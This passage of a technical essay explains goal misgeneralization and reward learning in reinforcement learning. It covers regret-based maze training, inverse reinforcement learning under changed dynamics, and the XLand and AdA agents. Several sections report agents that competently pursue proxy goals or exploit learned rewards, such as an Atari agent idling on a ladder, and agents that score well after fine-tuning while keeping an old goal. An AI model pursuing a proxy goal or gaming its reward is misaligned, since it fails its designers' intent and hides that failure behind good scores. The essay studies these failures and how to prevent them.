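An adversary that picks the levels where the agent's return is lowest tends to pick levels that nobody can solve, and the agent learns nothing from these. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, and for most training mixes about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. An adversary that maximises regret avoids unsolvable levels because their regret is 0.

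### How the training methods pick levels

The experiments use three small mazes modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues:

| Maze | Rewarded | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
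| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate because a few levels in the last column don't distinguish the goals, for example when the cheese is in the corner or behind walls.

In domain randomization, the standard method, the program generates 256 levels from a fixed mix, with a share α of them drawn from the last column. The agent plays 128 steps in each level, training updates the policy, and the program generates new levels.

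Prioritized level replay also draws new levels from this mix, but it keeps a store of 4,096 levels with an estimate of the agent's regret in each. In some cycles, the agent plays new levels only so that the program can estimate its regret, and the program stores the levels with the highest estimates. In other cycles, the program picks levels from the store, favouring those with high regret, then trains the agent on them and updates their estimates. If the agent learns to handle a level, its regret there falls and other levels replace that level.

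ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds another step. After each training cycle, it copies the levels the agent has just played and makes 12 small random changes to each copy, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret on each copy and keeps the copies with high estimates. In the main experiments, these edits never turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one by moving the cheese or the dish, and they never change the number of keys and chests. But once the store contains one distinguishing level, ACCEL can fill the store with variations of that level.

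Both regret-based methods need the best possible return in a level, and the researchers compared two ways of finding it. The oracle-latest estimator calculates it exactly. In the cheese mazes, the best return is γ^(d−1), where d is the length of the shortest path to the cheese. In keys and chests, the estimator checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. To estimate regret, it then subtracts the agent's latest average return in that level from the best return. Calculating the best return this way requires a program written for the particular maze, so the estimator isn't available for most problems.

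The max-latest estimator replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. It works for any environment but can miss the failure it is meant to detect. If the agent always goes to the corner and has never reached the cheese in a level, its highest and latest returns are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 even though the actual regret may be close to 1. The estimate rises above 0 only if the agent has reached the cheese before, perhaps by accident.

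### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tested shares of 0% and 100%. They then measured the agents' returns on distinguishing levels.

With domain randomization, about 10% of training levels had to be distinguishing levels for agents to learn the right goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above 0.

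This last result is impressive given how few distinguishing levels the program generates. With the published settings, a run in one of the cheese mazes generates about 1.6 million new levels. At a rate of one in 100,000, only about 16 come from the distinguishing generator. Under domain randomization, those 16 are a negligible share of the training levels. But ACCEL can keep one, produce variations of it and train the agent on those until its regret falls.

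The agents with low returns on distinguishing levels had mostly kept their skill and were pursuing the proxy goal. Low returns alone don't show this, because they could also result from lost skill. But these agents did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reliably reached the corner or the dish. In keys and chests, they carried more keys than they could use.

In keys and chests, one regret-based method, ACCEL with estimated regret, did worse than domain randomization. It rarely selected distinguishing levels. These levels have few chests, so an agent that concentrates on keys is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, and the max-latest estimator underestimates its regret. Prioritized level replay with the same estimator was less affected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility was a disadvantage because it could produce many variations of levels that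 only appeared to have high regret.

They argue that regret-based training should improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable system can also be a better adversary. The result in keys and chests suggests that a better adversary helps only if the regret estimates are good enough to guide it.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they play extra games to estimate regret. Longer training helped domain randomization but did not close the gap. In the dish maze with 0.1% distinguishing levels, it gradually learned the right goal when training continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

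The thresholds for domain randomization also depend on how easy the proxy goal is to learn. In the main experiments, the network's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input showed each position once, all the methods were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The 10% figure is therefore not a general rule, which is consistent with the large effect that 2% had in CoinRun.

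### Which rule changes the theory covers

In the theory, a level determines where the agent starts and what each action leads to, so closing the exit from L in the small map or changing the ko rule in Go could each count as a new level. But the reward function is the same in every level, so a new winning condition fits the theory only if the state records which condition applies.

The experiments are much narrower. They vary the walls, the positions of objects, and the numbers of keys and chests, but the mouse always moves in the same way and opening a chest always uses up one key. They therefore provide evidence about generalization to new boards, but not to new dynamics or winning conditions.

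The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can choose during training. When the training mix had no distinguishing levels and edits couldn't create them, agents trained with regret-based methods also learned the proxy goal. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely, the agent learned the right goal even with α at 0. In another test, the cheese in distinguishing training levels was always within a region around the corner, and some agents trained with regret-based methods still learned to find it elsewhere, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

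It can be hard to know which levels to include in training. Shah and colleagues point out that a learned goal may depend on anything that stayed fixed during training. They imagine an assistant trained to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than follow her preferences, and keep booking them when she would rather have a video call. A learned goal may depend in the same way on a rule that never changes in training.

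The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure when the reward is for reaching cheese. But in practice, a designer is most likely to have overlooked something in rare situations, and an adversary that seeks out those situations would train the agent on the designer's mistakes.

Finally, the agent may not be able to see which rules apply. Suppose the exit from L is sometimes closed, and the agent has to choose between L and A before it can tell whether the exit is open. Going through L is worth 0.9 if the exit is open and 0 if it is closed, while A is worth 0.81 either way.

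| Policy | Regret if open | Regret if closed |
|---|---|---|
| Always L | 0 | 0.81 |
| Always A | 0.09 | 0 |
| L one time in ten, otherwise A | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The last policy has the lowest worst-case regret. If the exit is then always open, the agent averages 0.819 instead of 0.9, and further training on the same objective won't improve this. For cases like this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that adds the unavoidable difference, here 0.081, to ε. An agent that received the rules as input, as KataGo does, would avoid this shortfall.

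### Asking for help and checking targets

If no level that distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy is available before deployment, no choice of training levels will help. The agent could instead recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when they disagree. In the corner maze, one model might head for the corner and another for the cheese. But the models may disagree so often that the system is of little use, or they might all learn the same proxy goal and never disagree about it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a related method from 2024, in which the agent can ask an expert for the best action in exchange for a penalty.

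*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using feedback from a large language model to supply information about the goal that the reward leaves out. This could help if the feedback reflects the fact that people looking for cheese don't usually care about corners, but the agent would then depend on the feedback also being right in unfamiliar cases.

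*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose their own targets and plan how to reach them. A separate estimator evaluates each target and can reject bad ones, which, according to the paper, should reduce both lost skill and goal misgeneralization. This should help when the agent proposes a target it can't reach. It seems less suited to the corner maze, where the corner is easy to reach but is the wrong goal.

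### Goals left over from earlier training

Another approach is to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained many of the agents on a second object, so the reward changed partway through. After training, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had been rewarded for reaching.

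The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess rating. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred colour, so the choice of proxy probably depends on the objects and the network.

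Agents also tended to keep valuing the features of their first goal after training on the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. In the simplest version, all features start at 0 and gain value at the same rate. With a target of 2, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. A black cross already has a value of 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to each of its features.

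| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then black cross | After black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

An agent that trained on both would prefer a red ring to a black ring, even though its latest training rewarded only a black object. Training on the black cross would not reveal this preference, because the agent has no red object to choose instead. Similarly, an agent that researchers fine-tune on a changed reward could score highly under the new reward and still prefer the old goal.

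In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents in the larger dataset. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so most of the variation seems to come from which goals an agent trained on rather than their order. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and all the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm.

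### Reading the policy itself

A person may be able to find the problem in a simple enough policy by reading it, before running any tests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes a case that first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). The policy is a decision tree. It chooses an action by working through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about whether a certain object is in a certain square near the agent.

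The agent, controlled by a decision tree, had to cross a small grid to a goal in the top right corner without stepping into lava. The goal and lava were always in the same places, and the agent solved the task consistently. But the tree's rules showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as its rules had suggested it would. Other kinds of policy failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen the reason by looking at a neural network's weights. After retraining with domain randomization, the agent used a new tree to identify the goal and walk to it.

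This works only if the tree is the policy the agent uses. Researchers often train a neural network and then build a tree that imitates it. In Marton's tests on control tasks, such trees often scored much worse than the networks they came from, so reading them could give the wrong idea of what the network had learned. His method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly with reinforcement learning. A large tree can still be hard to read, and a policy that works from raw images would probably need one.

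Marton presents the case as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck better fits Langosco and colleagues' description of lost skill. The tree contained a rule for following a wall, which may not amount to a goal. A better test would move the goal but leave the route along the wall open. If the agent then ignored the goal and reached the top right corner from many starting points, it would be competently pursuing the wrong goal.

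## Reward functions learned under one set of dynamics and used under another

The maze agents trained on a correct reward and sometimes still learned the wrong goal. For many tasks, nobody can write down a correct reward. A good driver, for example, may not be able to say how many points a smooth turn is worth compared with arriving a minute earlier. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from an expert's behaviour so that an agent can train on the inferred reward.

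The main reason to learn a reward is that it should transfer to new dynamics better than a policy does. On the small map where the exit from L closes, an agent that copies the expert's old route walks into a dead end, while an agent that knows G is the goal can plan a new route. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city. However, behaviour never fully determines the reward, and the parts the learner fills in may fit only the old dynamics.

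### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any expert. To exclude such answers, most of the theory assumes that the expert is slightly random and chooses better actions more often. Formally, the expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of its choices. How often it picks each action then shows how much better one action is than another. Under this assumption, a constant reward would predict purely random behaviour, so it no longer fits an expert that favours some actions.

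Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this still leaves a lot open. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then has those numbers as its values and makes the expert's policy π optimal:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy's action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they give only n(k − 1) independent equations, which leaves n numbers free. Watching the same expert in the same environment for longer does not reduce this number.

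### Potential-based shaping

Engineers sometimes exploit this freedom on purpose. Reward shaping adds extra rewards along the way to speed up learning, and in 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way to do this without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for each move to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

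Each move collects the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over an episode of T moves, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potential terms cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, the return of every route from s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best route stays the best. Someone who sees only the expert's choices therefore can't tell r from r̂.

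### A reward that contains the old map

On the small map, the stored values can serve as potentials: 0.9 for S, 1 for L, 0.9 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for G, where the episode ends.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to L | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| S to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 |
| L to G | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

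The shaped reward is -0.09 for taking the slower turn at S and 0 otherwise. It perfectly explains the expert's behavior on the old map.

Suppose the learner stores this reward by state and action, such as 0 for trying the exit in L. The exit then closes, and a new agent that knows the new dynamics exactly trains on the stored reward. Going to L and trying the exit gives a total stored reward of 0, while going through A and B gives −0.09. The agent therefore goes to L and gets a true return of 0 instead of the 0.81 it would have gotten through A and B.

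Looking ahead on the new map helped the agent with outdated values, but it can't help here because the outdated values are now part of the reward that the agent is trying to maximise.

The original shaping formula would have avoided the mistake because it uses the state the move actually leads to. A failed attempt to leave L ends the episode, so it earns 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The route into L then totals −0.9, well below −0.09. The stored version lacks this correction because it replaces s′ with the state the exit used to lead to. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) make this argument in general terms in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

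### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of dynamics, if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. To learn such a reward, they make it depend only on the state. A state-only reward doesn't assign values to actions, such as trying an exit, so it can't encode where the exit led under the old dynamics.

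A state-only reward can still contain shaping if γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the same for every action. This requires every state the agent can reach from s in one step to have the same potential. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some third state can lead to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, their potentials must be equal, and shaping only adds a constant. They conclude that, under this condition, if the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the expert will transfer to any dynamics. They also prove a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

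The small map doesn't meet the condition, because L and A are its only linked states. Suppose the learner infers a reward of 0.09 for arriving in L and nothing for reaching G. Under the true reward, going from S to L is better than going to A by 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and the expert has no other choices to make. The false reward therefore predicts the expert's behaviour exactly, including how often a slightly random expert turns towards A. After the exit closes, an agent following the false reward still goes to L. If the expert could also wait in each state, all the states would be linked, and an expert that left L promptly would show that L was not its goal.

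Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's, while the agent learns to make them indistinguishable. The discriminator scores each move with

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, ideal training makes g equal to the true reward and h equal to the value function, each up to a constant. The researchers then discard h and train a new agent on g.

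They tested this in two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by passing through an opening on the left of a wall. They then moved the opening to the right. Only the state-only reward learned with AIRL consistently led the point to the goal. Rewards that depended on both states and actions encouraged it to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

In the second, a four-legged "ant" had learned to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on each learned reward. These are average scores over five runs:

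| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| The old policy, learned by imitation | −58.8 |
| A reward over states and actions from an older method, GAN-GCL | −44.8 |
| A state-only reward from GAN-GCL | −43.4 |
| A state-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

When trained with the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored about halfway between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The comparison with GAN-GCL is less informative because that method had already done badly on the original task.

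Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the dynamics stay the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

Some goals depend on actions, such as walking without wasting energy. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) allows for these goals by limiting what the discriminator can learn about the dynamics. Separate encoders compress the state and the action, and training removes information that would help predict the next state. The reward can then depend on the action but is based on little information about where the action leads.

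Late in training, the discriminator learns mostly from a skilled agent's behavior and may lose its ability to evaluate a beginner's. It could then give misleading rewards to a new agent that starts from scratch, so Luo and colleagues combine discriminators from throughout training. They report that their method achieved higher returns than comparable methods on four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics.

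### Disputed conditions for learning from one expert

Other researchers found that AIRL's rewards often transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to the algorithm that trains the agent. Many later versions of AIRL used soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for random behaviour to the task reward. If the expert maximised task reward alone, the learned reward has to offset this bonus, and the correction depends on the expert's policy, which in turn depends on the old dynamics. The paper recommends learning the reward with proximal policy optimization, which lacks this bonus, and using soft actor-critic only for training in the new environment.

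They also replace Fu and colleagues' condition with one about a matrix. Let each row of P list the probabilities of the next state when the expert acts in a given state, and let I be the identity matrix. The condition is

rank(P − I) = n − 1

where n is the number of states and the rank counts the independent rows. In their counterexample to the older condition, the middle one of three states leads to each of the three with probability 1/3, and the other two never change. All three states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

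Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments almost always meet the rank condition. They treat the unknown transition probabilities as random and show that the rank is then n − 1 with high probability. They attribute poor transfer to unstable training rather than to AIRL itself.

But meeting the rank condition doesn't seem to be enough. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* solves its equations with the difference between the learned and true rewards set to 0, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Suppose a delivery robot works in changeable weather that it can't influence. Adding a bonus for rain to its reward wouldn't change its behaviour, so a learner can't tell whether the bonus exists. Yet the environment can satisfy the rank condition, and even Fu and colleagues' linking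 condition, because the robot moves between rainy and dry states by chance.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that observing any number of experts can't reveal how much they value the weather itself if none of them can control it. This uncertainty does no harm as long as new agents can't control the weather either.

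### Watching an expert in two environments

Other ambiguities disappear if the same expert acts under different dynamics. Suppose there are two rooms, each with two buttons. In the first environment, button *a* always leads to room 1 and button *b* to room 2. The expert usually presses *a*, which may be because it likes being in room 1 or because it likes pressing *a*.

In the second environment, an experimenter has swapped the wires, so button *a* leads to room 2 and button *b* leads to room 1. An expert that likes room 1 now usually presses *b*, while one that likes button *a* keeps pressing it. The learner could not distinguish these explanations by watching the expert in only one environment, however long it watched.

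*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether any ambiguity remains: can one reward be shaped differently in the two environments so that the results are identical? Let f and g be the potentials in the first and second environments. Comparing the same button in both rooms gives

f(1) − f(2) = g(1) − g(2)

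and comparing the two buttons in one room gives

f(1) − f(2) = g(2) − g(1)

Both equations hold only if the differences are 0. The potentials are then constant, so the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on actions.

Rolland and colleagues turn this into a general check. For each environment, they build a matrix that turns potentials into shaping rewards, with a row for every combination of state and action. The experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the two matrices, placed side by side, have a combined rank of 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. For the two rooms, that rank is 3. The condition for a single expert is different. Cao and colleagues show that two different discount factors can also be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, because an impatient expert and a patient one weigh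 future rewards differently.

The check assumes that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it can be badly misleading when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. Their first environment moves between two states at random, and actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state changes the odds by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above 0. But if the learner reverses the true reward, making the good state bad, the first expert still looks optimal and the second looks nearly optimal. In an environment where actions matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward tries to leave the state that the expert wanted to be in.

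They therefore measure how different the two environments are with an angle θ between their sets of possible shaping rewards. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most a constant times

ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

Halving a small angle roughly quadruples this bound. A reward learned from one expert has a guarantee only for dynamics close to the original ones.

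The test used a grid in which wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra step. The reward was learned from two experts, one acting in a north wind and the other in an east wind. When these winds were stronger, the learned reward transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with no wind but rearranged controls. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Its constant can grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans, so the guarantee may require an impractical number of demonstrations.

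### Choosing where to watch

When demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, the learner can choose the dynamics in which to watch the expert. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight, but it needs a skilled operator to record every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-phase method. The learner first goes through all the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

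After the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. The guarantee extends to any other dynamics, but with an added error that more demonstrations can't remove. This error comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the available ones can reveal. For example, if no available environment lets the expert influence the weather, choosing carefully among them won't reveal the expert's preferences about it.

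In one experiment, the learner saw 100 demonstrations in ten randomly generated environments, which had 20 states each and differed from one another to varying degrees. The researchers then tested what it had learned on 1,000 new sets of dynamics.

| Method | Worst loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Active choice, without the first phase | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | 13.63 |
| An earlier method for choosing environments | 16.52 |
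| Each environment in turn | 19.59 |
| Copying the expert's behaviour in one environment | 20.01 |
| Inferring a reward in one environment | 24.36 |

The last two rows show that a reward doesn't always transfer better than a policy. With only one environment to learn from, copying behaviour worked better than inferring the reward, both here and when the ten environments were all about equally different. The version without the first phase did best even though the guarantee doesn't cover it, so the first phase is probably longer than it needs to be.

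In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, active choice without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The active method often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. Regret-based training avoids such mazes, but they can be useful for learning a reward, because an expert that wanders at random through the open part of a maze shows that no square there is better than another.

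These environments are small enough for a computer to list every state. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal, with a known degree of randomness. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold if the expert is not optimal, with an additional error proportional to the shortfall.

### Means treated as ends

A learning algorithm can also misinterpret people's choices. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips and ask which they prefer. The algorithm usually treats their answers as comparisons of the rewards within the clips, but people may also consider what would happen after each clip ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine the extreme case, in which each clip shows a single move and people judge the move by the value of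 the state it leads to. They prove that, with enough comparisons of the right kind, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

Suppose this happens on the small map and the agent can wait. Each time it enters a state or waits there, it receives that state's stored value. Reaching G still gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

| Plan from S | Total learned reward |
|---|---|
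| L, then G | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| A, B, then G | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.61 |
| Wait in B for ever | 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9 |
| Wait in L for ever | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 |

The agent goes to L and stays there, so its true return is 0, even though the exit is open and its knowledge of the map is correct. Potential-based shaping avoids this because each wait in L would earn 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1.

A much smaller error is enough to keep the agent in L. Suppose the reward is correct except for a bonus b each time the agent enters L or waits there. Once in L, the agent can leave and collect 1, or wait forever and collect b/(1 − γ), which is 10b when the discount factor γ is 0.9. It stays if b is above 0.1, or above 0.01 when γ is 0.99. If waiting was impossible during training, a bonus of 0.2 would have looked harmless, because the agent would still have taken the shortest route to G. If the dynamics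 later changed to allow waiting, the agent would never reach G.

Marklund and colleagues' own example has three states and no discounting, so only the average reward per step counts. The common state pays 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. It leads to an instrumental state that costs 1, where the agent can stay or move on. Moving on leads to the terminal goal, which pays a large reward M, and then back to the common state. An extended version of the paper (2025) gives the best possible average as

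ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the true average reward is about 0.97. If the learned reward function wrongly assigns r to the instrumental state and is otherwise correct, the agent stays there forever when r exceeds εM/(1 + ε), or about 0.99. A value of r = 1, a hundredth of the reward for the real goal, therefore lowers the true average from 0.97 to −1, the worst possible.

A reward can also mix the true reward with the value function, whose share is β. However small β is, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. For β of at least 0.1, the proof requires M above 900 and ε below 1/30, though less extreme values may also be enough.

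The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues identify two features that should make small confusions harmful elsewhere. The agent can't return often to high-reward states, and it can return often to a state with high value but a reward well below average. The small map with waiting has both features, since G ends the episode and L doesn't.

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high while the agent was moving up the ladder, which suggests that it was given for progress towards the key.

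## Training on many generated rule sets: XLand, AdA and language models that play synthesised games

Watching an expert under two sets of dynamics can reveal things that watching under only one does not. Training an agent under many sets of rules might help for a similar reason, because no single rule holds often enough to become part of the agent's values or goal. KataGo applied this idea within Go. DeepMind's XLand and AdA extended it to huge numbers of generated games in a simulated 3D space, and GameSmith (October 2026) uses it to train language models.

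An agent playing a new game has to learn the rules, either from a description or by inferring them from what happens. It also has to play well under those rules and pursue the new game's goal instead of one left over from training. A single score can fail to separate these three abilities.

### XLand: new worlds and new goals

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, an environment where up to three players walk around, carry objects and use gadgets. A program builds each world from floor tiles and ramps, then adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours.

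In XLand, a goal combines simple conditions about what a player or object is near, on, seeing or holding. One goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". Over 900 time steps, the player earns a reward of 1 for each step in which its goal is true. There are about 200 conditions, and a goal can have up to three alternatives with up to three conditions each, which gives more than 10¹⁸ possible goals.

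In board-game terms, XLand changes the board and the winning condition. The controls and physics stay the same, although an action's result also depends on how the other players behave.

The agent receives its goal as an input, along with its view of the world. It does not observe its reward, so it has to infer from what it sees whether the goal is met. When a goal has alternatives, such as "A or B", the agent's network estimates a value for the whole goal and for each option. The best return for "A or B" can't be lower than the best return for A alone, so the network switches to an option when that option's estimate is higher than the estimate for the whole goal. In one episode, the agent was about to carry a black pyramid to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. The estimate for putting the pyramid next to the sphere jumped, and the agent did that instead. A new goal changes the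 agent's values without retraining, much as replacing w did for Amatya and colleagues' program, although the XLand network had to learn how goals affect values and their program could calculate it.

This variety also makes simple proxy goals unattractive. An agent that always fetched the purple sphere would fail most of its training tasks.

Stooke and colleagues kept 1,678 combinations of world and game out of training and tested the agent on each with seven co-players. They also held out 42 tasks designed by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the generated test tasks, where reward in a single time step was enough to count. The rest were impossible, for example because they required the opponent to pick something up. On the hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 585 out of 900, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

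The program accepted a task for training only if the agent did better on it than random play but had not yet mastered it. Without this filter, the score at the 10th percentile of test games fell by about 65%.

The agent also had strategic weaknesses. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, it faced an opponent that always went for the yellow sphere. The agent learned to steal that sphere, but it never deliberately went for the purple one, even though holding it would have earned the agent a reward and cancelled the opponent's.

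One episode gives some evidence that the agent recognised its goal. It had to place a purple cube near a black one and a yellow one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It rearranged the cubes for about 50 seconds until it found a correct layout by chance, looked at it, and left the cubes alone. The agent never saw a reward, so it couldn't have been reacting to one.

### AdA: rules the agent has to discover

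XLand's fixed physics gave the agent few rules to infer. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added production rules in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. When a rule's condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and new ones may take their place. For example, putting a yellow sphere near a black cube could turn the pair into a purple cube.

The environment can hide an entire rule, one of the objects in it, or the relation that triggers it. The agent, called AdA, still receives its goal, and unlike the earlier agent it also observes its rewards. It plays the same task several times in a row, in trials that each last 10 to 40 seconds. The objects return to their starting places after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory until the whole episode ends. Its weights do not change, so it must store whatever it learns about the hidden rules in that memory.

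Suppose AdA needs to hold a purple cube, but there are none. One hidden rule turns a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube, and another makes a yellow sphere and a black pyramid vanish. If the agent doesn't know which pair to try, and a wrong choice ruins the trial, it has an even chance of success. Without memory, it has the same chance in the second trial and wins one of the two on average. If it remembers the first result, it always wins the second trial, which raises its average to 1.5 wins. For the agent with memory, the value of taking the yellow sphere to the black cube rises from 0.5 to 1 after the first trial, with no change to the network's weights.

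AdA learned to adapt in this way by training on episodes of one to six trials. Its tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Choosing tasks by an estimate of regret, as in the maze experiments, worked much better than choosing them at random. Training on a pool of only 200 million tasks gave lower scores.

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks outside the training set, and more trials raised its score on over 80% of them. On 30 single-player tasks designed by hand, AdA and human players improved at similar rates. The human players reported lag, so the rates are a fairer comparison than the scores.

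AdA failed at a task called Spacer Tool, which people could solve. The task requires using one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. AdA also stopped improving after 13 trials. Training on episodes of up to 24 trials, with a longer memory, largely removed that limit.

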